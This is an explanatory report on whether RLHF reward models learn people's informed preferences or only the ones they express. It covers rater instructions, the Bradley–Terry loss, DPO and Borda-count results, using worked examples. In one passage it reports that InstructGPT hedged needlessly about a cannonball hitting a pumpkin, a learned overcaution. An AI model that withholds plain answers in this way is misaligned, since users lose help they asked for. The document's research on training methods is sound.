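# Whether reward models capture people's informed preferences or only the ones they express

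## How raters' choices become a reward, and what kinds of preference there are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Chatbot developers apply it to a language model that can already continue text, having learned to do so from a very large body of writing. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Most of the choices come from raters, people hired to compare or score answers. (Research papers also call them labelers or annotators.)

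The method assumes that a choice between two answers carries information about what people want, but the choice can also depend on a rater's false beliefs. Suppose a user with a cold asks a chatbot whether antibiotics would help. Answer A falsely states that a short course will clear the cold in two or three days. Answer B correctly explains that antibiotics probably won't help, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria, though a doctor may prescribe them if a bacterial infection follows. A rater who has always believed that antibiotics cure colds picks A, which is short and sounds confident. She would have picked B if she had spent five minutes reading about colds on a health service's website.

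### From a choice to a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the modern version of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using Atari games and simulated robots. They wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula, such as a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better clip in each pair. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, and about an hour of comparisons was enough to teach the backflip.

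Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described the version for chatbots that later work followed, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers themselves, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, for about 33,000 prompts (the texts users send), contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs of answers to compare, and the team trained the reward model on these comparisons. In the last stage, the chatbot answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the chatbot to raise the scores. The reward model replaced the raters in this stage, so the chatbot was trained on whatever the reward model had picked up from their choices,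 good or bad.

The method worked very well, judged by raters' preferences. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

To get from choices to scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

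P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability is one half if the scores are equal, and it rises towards one as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its probabilities match the choices in the data. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is for each comparison

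loss = −log P(the answer the rater chose)

averaged over all comparisons. The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to what the rater in fact picked, and large when it was confident and wrong.

Suppose 100 raters see the two answers about the cold and 80 of them pick A. The table gives the average loss for four possible gaps between the scores.

| r(A) − r(B) | Predicted share choosing A | Average loss |
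|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.513 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.500 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.649 |

The loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, where the prediction equals the share of raters who chose A. So the false answer gets the higher score. If all 100 raters look up the facts first and 90 of them pick B, the same formula puts B ahead by 2.20. The loss has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth affects the score only by affecting which answer raters choose.

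Real datasets rarely have 100 raters per pair. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons and relied on the reward model to pool information across similar cases. Pooling works well for slips of attention, which Christiano and colleagues also built into their formula as a 10% chance that the person answers at random. But a widely held false belief about antibiotics pushes many raters in the same direction, so collecting more of their choices only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

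### Only differences count

Adding 100 to the scores of both answers doesn't change the predicted choice, because the formula uses only the difference between them. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best chatbot. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers written by contractors averaged zero. This also means a comparison can't show that both answers are bad, since one would win even if both were false.

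When developers train the chatbot against these scores they add a brake. The chatbot maximises

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

on average, where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the chatbot gives that answer, and π_ref the same probability for the model before this stage of training. The second term penalises answers that have become much more likely than they were. The number β sets how strong the penalty is. Without it the chatbot could drift towards odd texts, unlike anything the raters compared, on which the reward model's scores mean little.

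This objective has an exact solution, and the solution shows how far training can magnify a majority. In the best chatbot, the odds of giving A rather than B equal the starting odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Take the gap of 1.39 from the table. With β at 1, the odds go up fourfold, so a model that began evenly split between the two answers would give A four times out of five, just as the raters chose. With β at 0.5 the factor is 16, and with β at 0.1 it is about a million. Four raters in five preferred the false answer, and the chatbot would give it practically every time. (Actual training only approximates the exact solution.)

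Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to drop the separate reward model. They rearranged the equation to express an answer's score as β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, where π is the chatbot's own probability of giving that answer, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a formula that trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but it takes the same comparisons as input and makes the same assumption about what produced them, so a rater who picks A for a bad reason affects the chatbot in the same way.

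The reward models trained by Ouyang and colleagues predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose data they had been trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other raters. Two raters agreed about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater would have. These figures measure only how well a reward model reproduces choices, and it could score perfectly even if raters would have chosen differently with better information. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, therefore prefer the name "reward model", because it describes a target for training without claiming that the target accurately represents human values.

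### The kinds of preference

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers distinguish several meanings of "preference". In the case of the cold, these meanings differ as follows.

- *Expressed preference*: what a person chooses or says she prefers when someone asks, with the knowledge and attention she has at that moment. The rater's expressed preference is for A. Many papers call this a stated preference.
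- *Revealed preference*: what an observer infers from a person's behaviour when the choice has consequences for her. If someone with a cold reads A and pays to see a doctor in the hope of antibiotics, her behaviour reveals that she prefers trying for them to waiting.
- *Informed preference*: what a person would prefer if she knew the relevant facts. Once the rater learns that antibiotics don't act on viruses, she prefers B.
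- *Reflective preference*: what a person would prefer, and endorse preferring, after thinking the matter through. The rater might notice that A won her over by sounding certain, and decide that this should count for little in medical advice.
- *Idealised preference*: what a person would prefer with full information and faultless reasoning. Nobody is ever in that position, so this is a limit that informed and reflective preferences approach.
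- *Interests*: what is good for a person, whether or not she prefers it. The user has an interest in recovering, and in avoiding the side effects of a drug that can't help her.

Writers classify preferences differently. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosophical paper on what AI systems should be aligned with, Gabriel (2020) defines informed preferences as what a person would want if she were both rational and informed. It is useful to separate these conditions because a person can meet either one without the other. If the rater believes that antibiotics cure colds, she could think for an hour about what she values in medical advice and still choose A. She could also know the facts and choose A in a hurry because it is shorter.

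A person's informed preferences can also conflict with their interests. A user might know that antibiotics won't treat her cold and still want them because doing something is comforting. Gabriel draws on Hume to make the general point that someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while having any ends at all, including ends that harm them.

An observer can record expressed and revealed preferences. Informed, reflective and idealised preferences are what someone would prefer under other conditions, so the evidence for them is always indirect. An experimenter can come closest to testing them directly by creating some of those conditions, for instance by giving the rater the facts and asking again, but the rater will still have only the facts the experimenter thought to provide.

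How much the distinctions matter depends on the question. In the textbook chapter *The Nature of Preferences*, Nathan Lambert, who writes on how chatbots are trained, contrasts two kinds of question. One asks which of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. No fact would settle that, and a reader's first choice may be about as good a guide to her preference as anything else. The other asks who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. The question about the cold mixes the two. Whether antibiotics work on colds has a right answer, but the rater is also judging tone, length and helpfulness, and she makes a single choice based on all of it.

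Finally, the *intended preference* is whichever of these the developer wants the reward model to represent. Developers convey it mainly through their instructions to raters, but the raters may express a different preference.

### Why a rating resembles a survey answer

Economists have long treated purchases as better evidence of what people prefer than answers to questions, since a buyer gives something up. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) traces the idea of revealed preference to Paul Samuelson in 1938. A rater resembles a buyer in that she picks one of two concrete things, but she gives nothing up. A rater comparing answers about cold remedies, for example, has no cold, will take no pills, and goes on to the next pair whichever answer she marks. She is responding to a question that someone else wrote, on a topic she may never have considered, in a format that usually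 requires her to answer.

Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences" of a specific group. They list the instructions, the people who gave them, and the setting of a paid job as influences on those preferences. *Preferences*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, also treats ratings of AI outputs as a use of stated preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) goes further and takes up the view that such judgements are survey measurements, which would make collecting preference data a matter of survey design.

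If that is right, raters' choices are subject to the known problems of surveys. People sometimes give an answer without holding any opinion (a non-attitude), or form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind (a constructed preference). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that methods for learning preferences typically assume people have stable preferences that questions can elicit. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) split this assumption into two parts, that the rater has a preference about the answer and that the task validly captures it. They think both parts often hold when one answer is clearly better than the other, but are much less reliable when raters judge political neutrality, harmfulness or emotional support.

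The rater in the example would pass many of the checks that this literature proposes. She has a definite view about antibiotics, and she would probably pick A again next month or with the answers in the opposite order. Her preference is real but rests on a false belief. Consistency tests are poorly suited to detecting such errors, though they can identify raters who have no opinion.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with a chance of real payment, and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a person's choices and another copy her instructions, and had both predict what she would pick in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%. Two past choices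 were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. This is modest support for collecting comparisons, as developers do, over asking people to describe what they want. It doesn't isolate the effect of real stakes, because both the choices and the instructions could affect what participants were paid. More importantly, participants could see every prize and probability, while the rater comparing A and B in the question about the cold could not see the one fact that decides between them.

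People can lack relevant facts even when their choices have real stakes. Someone who believes answer A may well pay for a doctor's visit because of it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that aligning AI systems with revealed preferences is not enough, since preferences may be misinformed, harmful, underspecified, or adapted to poor circumstances.

### Raters and users

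The rater is also a different person from the user, who asked the question and will use the answer. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors judge answers, mostly to prompts that OpenAI's customers had written. The team asked the contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, to infer what the customer wanted. It acknowledged that they could get this wrong, since they saw only the text of the prompt and didn't know where the answer would be used. So even a well-informed rater is guessing what a stranger would want, and the developer's instructions shape her guess.

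Developers also collect preferences from users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes preference data as coming from both paid work and consumer use. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* shows examples of both, including a ChatGPT screen that offers a user two answers side by side and a research demo with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A user asking about her own cold doesn't have to guess what the question meant, and she has a reason to care about the answer. But she may know no more about antibiotics than the rater did, and if she presses the button as soon as she finishes reading, she doesn't yet know how following the advice will turn out.

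### Two questions

The literature on reward models has two recurring disputes, which call for different kinds of evidence. One is factual and concerns which preferences the data capture. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists as an open question whether pairwise choices capture preferences in their intended form. Experiments can help answer this, for example by giving raters the facts and counting how many switch from A to B.

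The other dispute is about which preferences the data ought to capture, and counting how many raters change their answers can't settle it. Gabriel argues that what people do or already believe can't by itself establish what an AI system should do, because people can be mistaken. If every rater who checks the facts switches to answer B, the developer knows that the original choices misrepresented the raters' informed preferences, but still has to decide how the chatbot should respond to a user who has read the same facts and wants to hear answer A.

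## What developers ask raters to judge

Whom a developer hired as raters, what it told them to do and how it checked their work are better evidence of what it hoped to learn than the dataset of their choices, which doesn't record the developer's aims. In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, each published a detailed account of these practices. The two companies wanted noticeably different things from their raters. Both accounts are four years old, so they show how the method began but can't be assumed to describe current training.

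### OpenAI: agreement with the researchers

Ouyang and colleagues, who developed the InstructGPT chatbots, acknowledge that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the raters' instructions and answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

The researchers also looked for applicants who agreed with them. Both groups flagged sensitive texts, such as toxic or political ones, and ranked answers by quality, and the researchers wanted applicants to match them at least 75% of the time. Applicants then wrote replies to delicate prompts, for which the researchers looked for an average score of six out of seven. These cutoffs were soft, partly because the team also considered which topics and cultural groups applicants felt able to judge.

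OpenAI changed its instructions to raters during the project. For the training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, leaving for later the difficult question of when a chatbot should refuse a request. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned from choices made under different priorities from the ones the researchers used to judge the finished chatbot.

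The instructions OpenAI printed in the paper are for the final evaluation. They allow a rater to prefer an answer that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, except in high-stakes areas such as medical advice. The question about the cold is medical, so under this rule a rater should choose answer B, the accurate one. But a rater who believes that antibiotics cure colds sees no conflict between helpfulness and truth, so she can follow the rule carefully and still choose A. OpenAI also generally told raters to skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge, but this only helps if raters know they lack it.

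Instructions to raters can also have side effects. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. The researchers had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. They suspected that raters had therefore favoured hedged answers, and that the reward model had learned to score these highly.

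### Anthropic: the raters' own judgement

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a looser approach, in which they mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Each rater held a conversation with a chatbot, saw two possible replies at every turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. Because these raters had written the messages themselves, they didn't have to guess what a customer meant, as OpenAI's raters did. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour and marked the more harmful of the two replies.

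The researchers chose raters for their varied and sophisticated conversations, not for agreement with the researchers' own labels, guessing that people who write well also judge well. They picked them from about 20 people who had produced some 80% of the data. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lighter checking. When the researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They suspected that this sample was unusually hard, since their reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

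Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful". In a page of detailed instructions, it warned them that the chatbot made up facts, websites and statistics, asked them to check claims, and marked sample replies as good or terrible. In one sample, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat. One reply includes an invented figure of 70% and recommends feeding the animals right next to each other at every meal, advice that Anthropic explains is wrong. Researchers also discussed difficult cases with selected raters over Slack.

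On factual matters, then, Anthropic was asking raters for something close to an informed preference. But the team writes that it did not expect raters to check facts much, and reports that they often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking on them.

The reward models made similar mistakes. In one test, a user asks how the US presidential election works. One reply admits ignorance and suggests a Google search. The other fluently explains the process but gives the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250 (the real figures are 538 and 270). Anthropic's researchers had labelled the honest reply as better, but the reward model strongly preferred the false one. It chose correctly on 86% of the test pairs, but in its three most confident errors it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an admission of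 ignorance. The researchers point out that people wrote these replies, while the reward model was trained only on replies written by chatbots. The unfamiliar text may explain part of the failure.

### Three roles for a rater

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely make clear what raters' judgements are for. He distinguishes three possible roles.

In the role he calls *extension*, the rater judges cases the developer has no time to consider. She should answer as the developer would, and the developer can overrule her whenever it thinks she didn't.

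In the *evidence* role, the rater's judgement is a reason to believe something, so a developer who disagrees can't rationally ignore it. The judgement may be evidence about a fact, such as whether antibiotics work on colds, or about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a joke offensive.

In the *authority* role, raters decide how the chatbot should behave, somewhat as a small legislature would. Their decision counts because of who they are, even if the developer thinks it is wrong. Coyne says the raters must be a random or representative sample of the population for this to hold, and the developer probably has to agree to be bound by their decisions.

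The roles call for different ways of collecting data.

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer does | Which answer best fits company policy? | Developer's own labels, or agreement among raters | A single verdict, with disagreement as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among raters | A single verdict is usually enough |
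| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither developer's labels nor agreement | The share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither developer's labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

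Combining factual judgements into a single verdict relies on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If raters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than one rater. With 11 raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. But if each is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority is less reliable than one rater. In the example of the cold, one rater in five picks the correct answer, so a majority of 11 such raters would be right about 1% of the time. This is why Coyne's advice to hire experts matters so much for factual questions.

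When developers want to learn a community's views, they need to preserve the share of raters on each side. A reward model can represent that share as a gap between scores, but as the previous section showed, training the chatbot can erase it if the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as mainly extension and Anthropic's 2022 project as mainly evidence. The second label seems only partly right, because Anthropic's detailed instructions supplied many verdicts in advance. Neither group of raters could plausibly claim authority. Of the 28 selected raters who answered Anthropic's survey, none was 55 or older and 20 had a college degree. About three quarters of the 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey were under 35.

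### Mixing the roles, and choosing between them

A developer can't coherently pick raters for agreeing with it and then treat them as independent representatives of the public. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because agreeing with the developer is different from being right. Coyne allows an exception when the developer wants raters to follow the facts, in which case it should hire people who are good at finding them, even if they disagree with it. Anthropic's request that raters check claims fits this exception, but its method of selecting raters by the quality of their conversations does not. Evidence and authority combine more easily, as in a jury, whose verdict binds people partly because jurors are chosen at random and partly because juries tend to get things right.

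Coyne describes three ways that confusion about the roles does damage, one of which is that parts of the process work against each other. For example, a developer that wants raters to report a community's standards defeats that purpose if it dismisses raters who disagree with it. He finds minor cases of this in both 2022 projects. OpenAI wanted raters to follow its view but also asked about their independent knowledge of sensitive speech. Anthropic hired people for their independent judgement, but its Slack discussions made that judgement less independent.

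Vague instructions leave raters to choose their own role. OpenAI asked raters to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't say by whose standard. One rater may then apply what she takes to be company policy, another her own values and a third what she thinks most people believe, and the reward model is trained on the mixture of their judgments. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters often disagree, although he doesn't test the idea.

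A developer may tell the public that it deferred to experts or to a representative panel even though it kept control. Responsibility for harmful answers then appears to shift to the raters.

Coyne would choose the raters' role according to what makes an answer right. For a question of fact, such as a medication dose, raters should supply evidence of the correct answer, and for offensiveness, evidence of the community's standards. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, either extension or authority can be appropriate, depending on other considerations. A company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds, so it can set the tone itself. Extension also has the advantage of leaving responsibility clearly with the developer. But whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy affects everyone, so Coyne would let representative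 raters decide.

Raters therefore have to judge too much at once when they make one overall choice between two answers. Coyne recommends collecting data on each quality separately. For the question about the cold, doctors could judge accuracy while other raters applied the company's guidelines on tone. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much accuracy should weigh against tone. Coyne leaves that question open, but he points out that raters making a single overall choice also weigh the two, without anyone having decided how.

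### Two targets a rater can miss

A rater's choice can differ from the developer's view or from what she would choose if she knew the facts. Either error can occur without the other.

A rater who picks A without knowing about colds may miss both the developer's target and her own informed preference, since the developer wants accurate medical advice and she would want it too once she had read about colds. A rater who has read about colds may still prefer a two-line answer to the developer's preferred version with three caveats, and so miss only the developer's target. A rater who rewards hedging about the pumpkin because the developer asked her to meets the developer's target, though she might prefer to be told that the pumpkin explodes.

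Comparing raters with researchers can detect only disagreement with the developer's view. Anthropic's 63% figure doesn't distinguish among disagreements caused by a rater not checking something, a researcher's mistake, and a difference in taste or values. OpenAI's 75% cutoff has the same limit, and it could screen out an applicant who knew more than the researchers.

The rater's role determines which error matters more. If her job is to apply the developer's standards to new cases, disagreeing with the developer is a mistake even when she is well informed. If she has authority over the standards themselves, her disagreement is legitimate, although a judgment based on a false belief may still fail to give her what she wants.

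### How much is left to the rater

Even a developer with a clear target can't write a rule for every pair of answers. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the room this leaves for judgment "alignment discretion", by analogy with a judge weighing conflicting legal principles. They measured it in two public datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF.

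The 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", came from an earlier project in which members of the public helped write a chatbot's constitution. For each pair of answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged, one principle at a time, which answer fitted better or whether neither did. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

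Where the principles favored the same answer, raters still chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so in 14.4% of cases when giving a general preference and 20.0% when judging only helpfulness. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is stronger than the evidence supports. Anthropic's raters had never seen the 21 principles, so they weren't disobeying them. GPT-4o may also have misread the principles, as the team acknowledges. When the team had other AI systems choose between the answers in Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the other answer in 9% of these cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 16%, so some of the raters' 28.9% probably comes from peculiarities in GPT-4o's readings.

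Cases where principles conflicted are more informative about raters' discretion, because the raters had to decide what mattered. In Anthropic's data, they tended to favor rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and gave low priority to being helpful or obedient and to protecting free speech, which suits a task about harm. They didn't favor any principle every time, so they were weighing the principles case by case.

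Reward models that the team trained on Anthropic's data copied these priorities fairly well, ordering 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the raters. The team then used those reward models to train two chatbots, which differed from the raters on 44% and 71% of pairs, no better than before the training. The team tested the chatbots by asking them to choose between answers, and those choices may not match how they write their own. Still, the results suggest that a chatbot can fail to learn raters' priorities even when its reward model has learned them.

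### From raters to written principles

Developers began to replace some human choices almost as soon as the method caught on. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human choices for helpfulness but had an AI system judge harmlessness, guided by written principles. According to Coyne, early studies suggest that such AI feedback performs about as well as human feedback or better, at much lower cost.

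Discretion remains when an AI system does the rating. The developer chooses the principles, and the AI system interprets them using what it learned from its training text. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the system draws one principle each time it compares two answers. If two principles conflict, which answer wins depends on the principle drawn.

Both companies now publish longer statements of how they want their models to behave. In the constitution it released in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid encouraging reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to help users without flattering them or always agreeing with them. Both companies therefore want their models to do more than satisfy whatever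 a user wants at the moment.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it intended its researchers and raters to use the Model Spec as guidelines. The raters' role would then be extension, meaning that they apply OpenAI's judgments to particular answers. Anthropic says that Claude itself uses its constitution to produce training data, including rankings of answers.

For some tasks developers need neither human nor AI judges, because a program can check the result. It can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. A rater's false beliefs can't affect a reward based on such a check. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it trained its R1 model this way on mathematics, coding and logic, but still used reward models for general requests. No simple program can judge an answer to someone with a cold who hopes for antibiotics, so training on questions like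 this still needs a human or AI judge.

Outsiders can seldom see what that judge was told. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that developers had rarely released reward models or evaluated them rigorously, even though the finished chatbots faced heavy scrutiny. Three years later, Coyne still finds that developers' technical reports often give only a partial justification for their choices about raters, or none. Buyl and colleagues limited their study to two datasets because so little preference data is public. The lack of data also makes it hard for outsiders to establish how much of a current chatbot's training depends on human choices. A published constitution shows what a company hopes its chatbot will do, but outsiders can't check whether the reward model matches it without the raters' instructions and the data.

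## What choice data can and cannot reveal in theory

A rater's choice depends on both her beliefs and her values, and different combinations of the two can lead to the same choice. Collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't separate her beliefs from her values. Researchers have proved several results of this sort, each under different assumptions about raters, and some of those assumptions still allow the two to be separated in other ways.

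### One choice, many explanations

In the example of the cold, answer A was false, but other cases leave more room for doubt. Suppose a user's laptop won't switch on. Answer A states that the battery is dead and tells her to buy a new one. Answer B lists a few tests that would find the fault. Joan, a rater, values B at 1 whether or not A's diagnosis is right. She values A at 3 if the diagnosis is right and at −3 if it is wrong, because the user would then pay for a battery she didn't need.

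Joan thinks A is 90% likely to be right, so its expected worth to her is

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−3) = 2.4

This is 1.4 more than B is worth to her, so by the Bradley–Terry formula she picks A 80% of the time. But suppose dead batteries cause only 40% of such faults. If Joan knew that, A would be worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−3) = −0.6 to her, so she would pick it 17% of the time.

Peter, another rater, knows that A has a 40% chance of being right. But he likes a definite answer so much that he values A at 2 even when it is wrong. For him A is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4, so he picks it 80% of the time too. A reward model fitted to Joan's choices therefore gives A the same lead as one fitted to Peter's, even though Joan would prefer B if she were informed and Peter does prefer A.

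Joan and Peter are two points on a line. Every rater in the table below values a correct A at 3 and B at 1.

| Belief that A is right | Worth of a wrong A | Picks A now | Picks A on learning that the chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (Joan) | −3 | 80% | 17% |
| 80% | 0 | 80% | 55% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 80% | 75% |
| 40% (Peter) | 2 | 80% | 80% |

A thousand more choices between A and B would measure the 80% more precisely but would not help the developer tell which row a rater is in. A developer who only wants to predict expressed preferences doesn't need to know the row, but it matters a lot for predicting informed preferences, because the last column ranges from a clear win for B to a clear win for A.

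### When some raters know the facts

The Bradley–Terry formula treats all choices as if they came from a single set of scores. But raters differ in expertise, attention and values, as a 2026 statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out.

Suppose everyone in the pool has Joan's values, 20% of them know that the chance is 40%, and the rest share her mistake. The share of choices that go to A is

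0.8 × 80.2% + 0.2 × 16.8% = 67.5%

So A still wins about two thirds of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.73 higher than B. The informed raters reduced A's lead but didn't reverse it. About 48% of the pool would have to be informed for B to tie with A. With the weak penalty from the first section (β at 0.1), even a lead of 0.73 multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving A by about 1,500.

All these raters want the same thing and would lean towards B if they knew the odds, so this isn't a dispute about values that a vote might fairly settle. The reward model receives only the question, the answers and the choice, so it can't give more weight to the raters who know about laptops.

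### Hidden differences and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out in *Distributional Preference Learning* what a reward model learns from a mixture like this. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input. Their examples include who the rater is, lapses of reasoning, and which instructions the rater was following. A rater's beliefs about laptop batteries also fit the definition.

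They proved that standard training on such data ranks answers by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over its opponents. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. It also assumes that within a given context a rater always picks the answer she thinks is better, so all the apparent randomness comes from the hidden differences.

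Apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite, the scores that minimise the loss make each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equal to its actual average win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their actual average win rates.

With only two answers, this is majority rule, but adding a third can change which one wins. Let C be a badly written copy of A, with the same diagnosis. Of 100 raters, 60 know the facts and rank B first, then A, then C. The other 40 trust the diagnosis and rank A first, then C, then B.

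| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| B | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| C | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

B beats both others head to head, but A gets the highest score because everybody prefers it to its bad copy. Informed raters would now have to make up more than two thirds of the pool for B to score highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of links between voting theory and machine learning, describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head.

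The reward model fits these choices badly. It would predict that 58% of raters pick A over B, when only 40% do. A developer could spot the discrepancy by asking many raters about the same pair, but OpenAI collected a single label for most comparisons, as noted in the first section.

Voting theorists also know that the Borda count rewards misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 informed raters falsely claimed to prefer C to A, A's average would drop to 40% and B would win with 60%, which is a better result than their honest reports produce.

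The Borda count also ignores how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from well-off families and find information about Pell Grants, aid for poorer students, mildly annoying. For poorer students, that information could determine whether they can afford college. Averaging everyone's benefits would favour including it, but the Borda count teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

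Siththaranjan and colleagues show that counting wins gives the same ranking as averaging the benefits if the hidden differences act like random noise that is independent for each answer and equally spread for all of them. Slips of attention may roughly fit this description, but a shared false belief doesn't, because it favours some answers over others. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data.

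Even recovering the average wouldn't be enough to find informed preferences. In the pool where 20% of raters know the odds, the average worth of A is 0.8 × 2.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 1.8, which is more than B's 1 because most raters are mistaken about the odds.

A developer can detect that something is hidden. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, and tested them on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the text of the conversation explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% on the harmlessness data alone, and only 53% on both together. The lower figure for the combined data revealed the conflict between the two tasks, even though no one had labelled it.

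The team then scored each answer near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that do badly under either task. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. The most cautious new version did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

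In the laptop example, this kind of caution would count against A if informed and misinformed raters disagreed about A. But it wouldn't help if nearly all raters shared Joan's belief, because there would be little disagreement to detect. A wide range of scores also doesn't show whether raters differ in what they know or in what they want.

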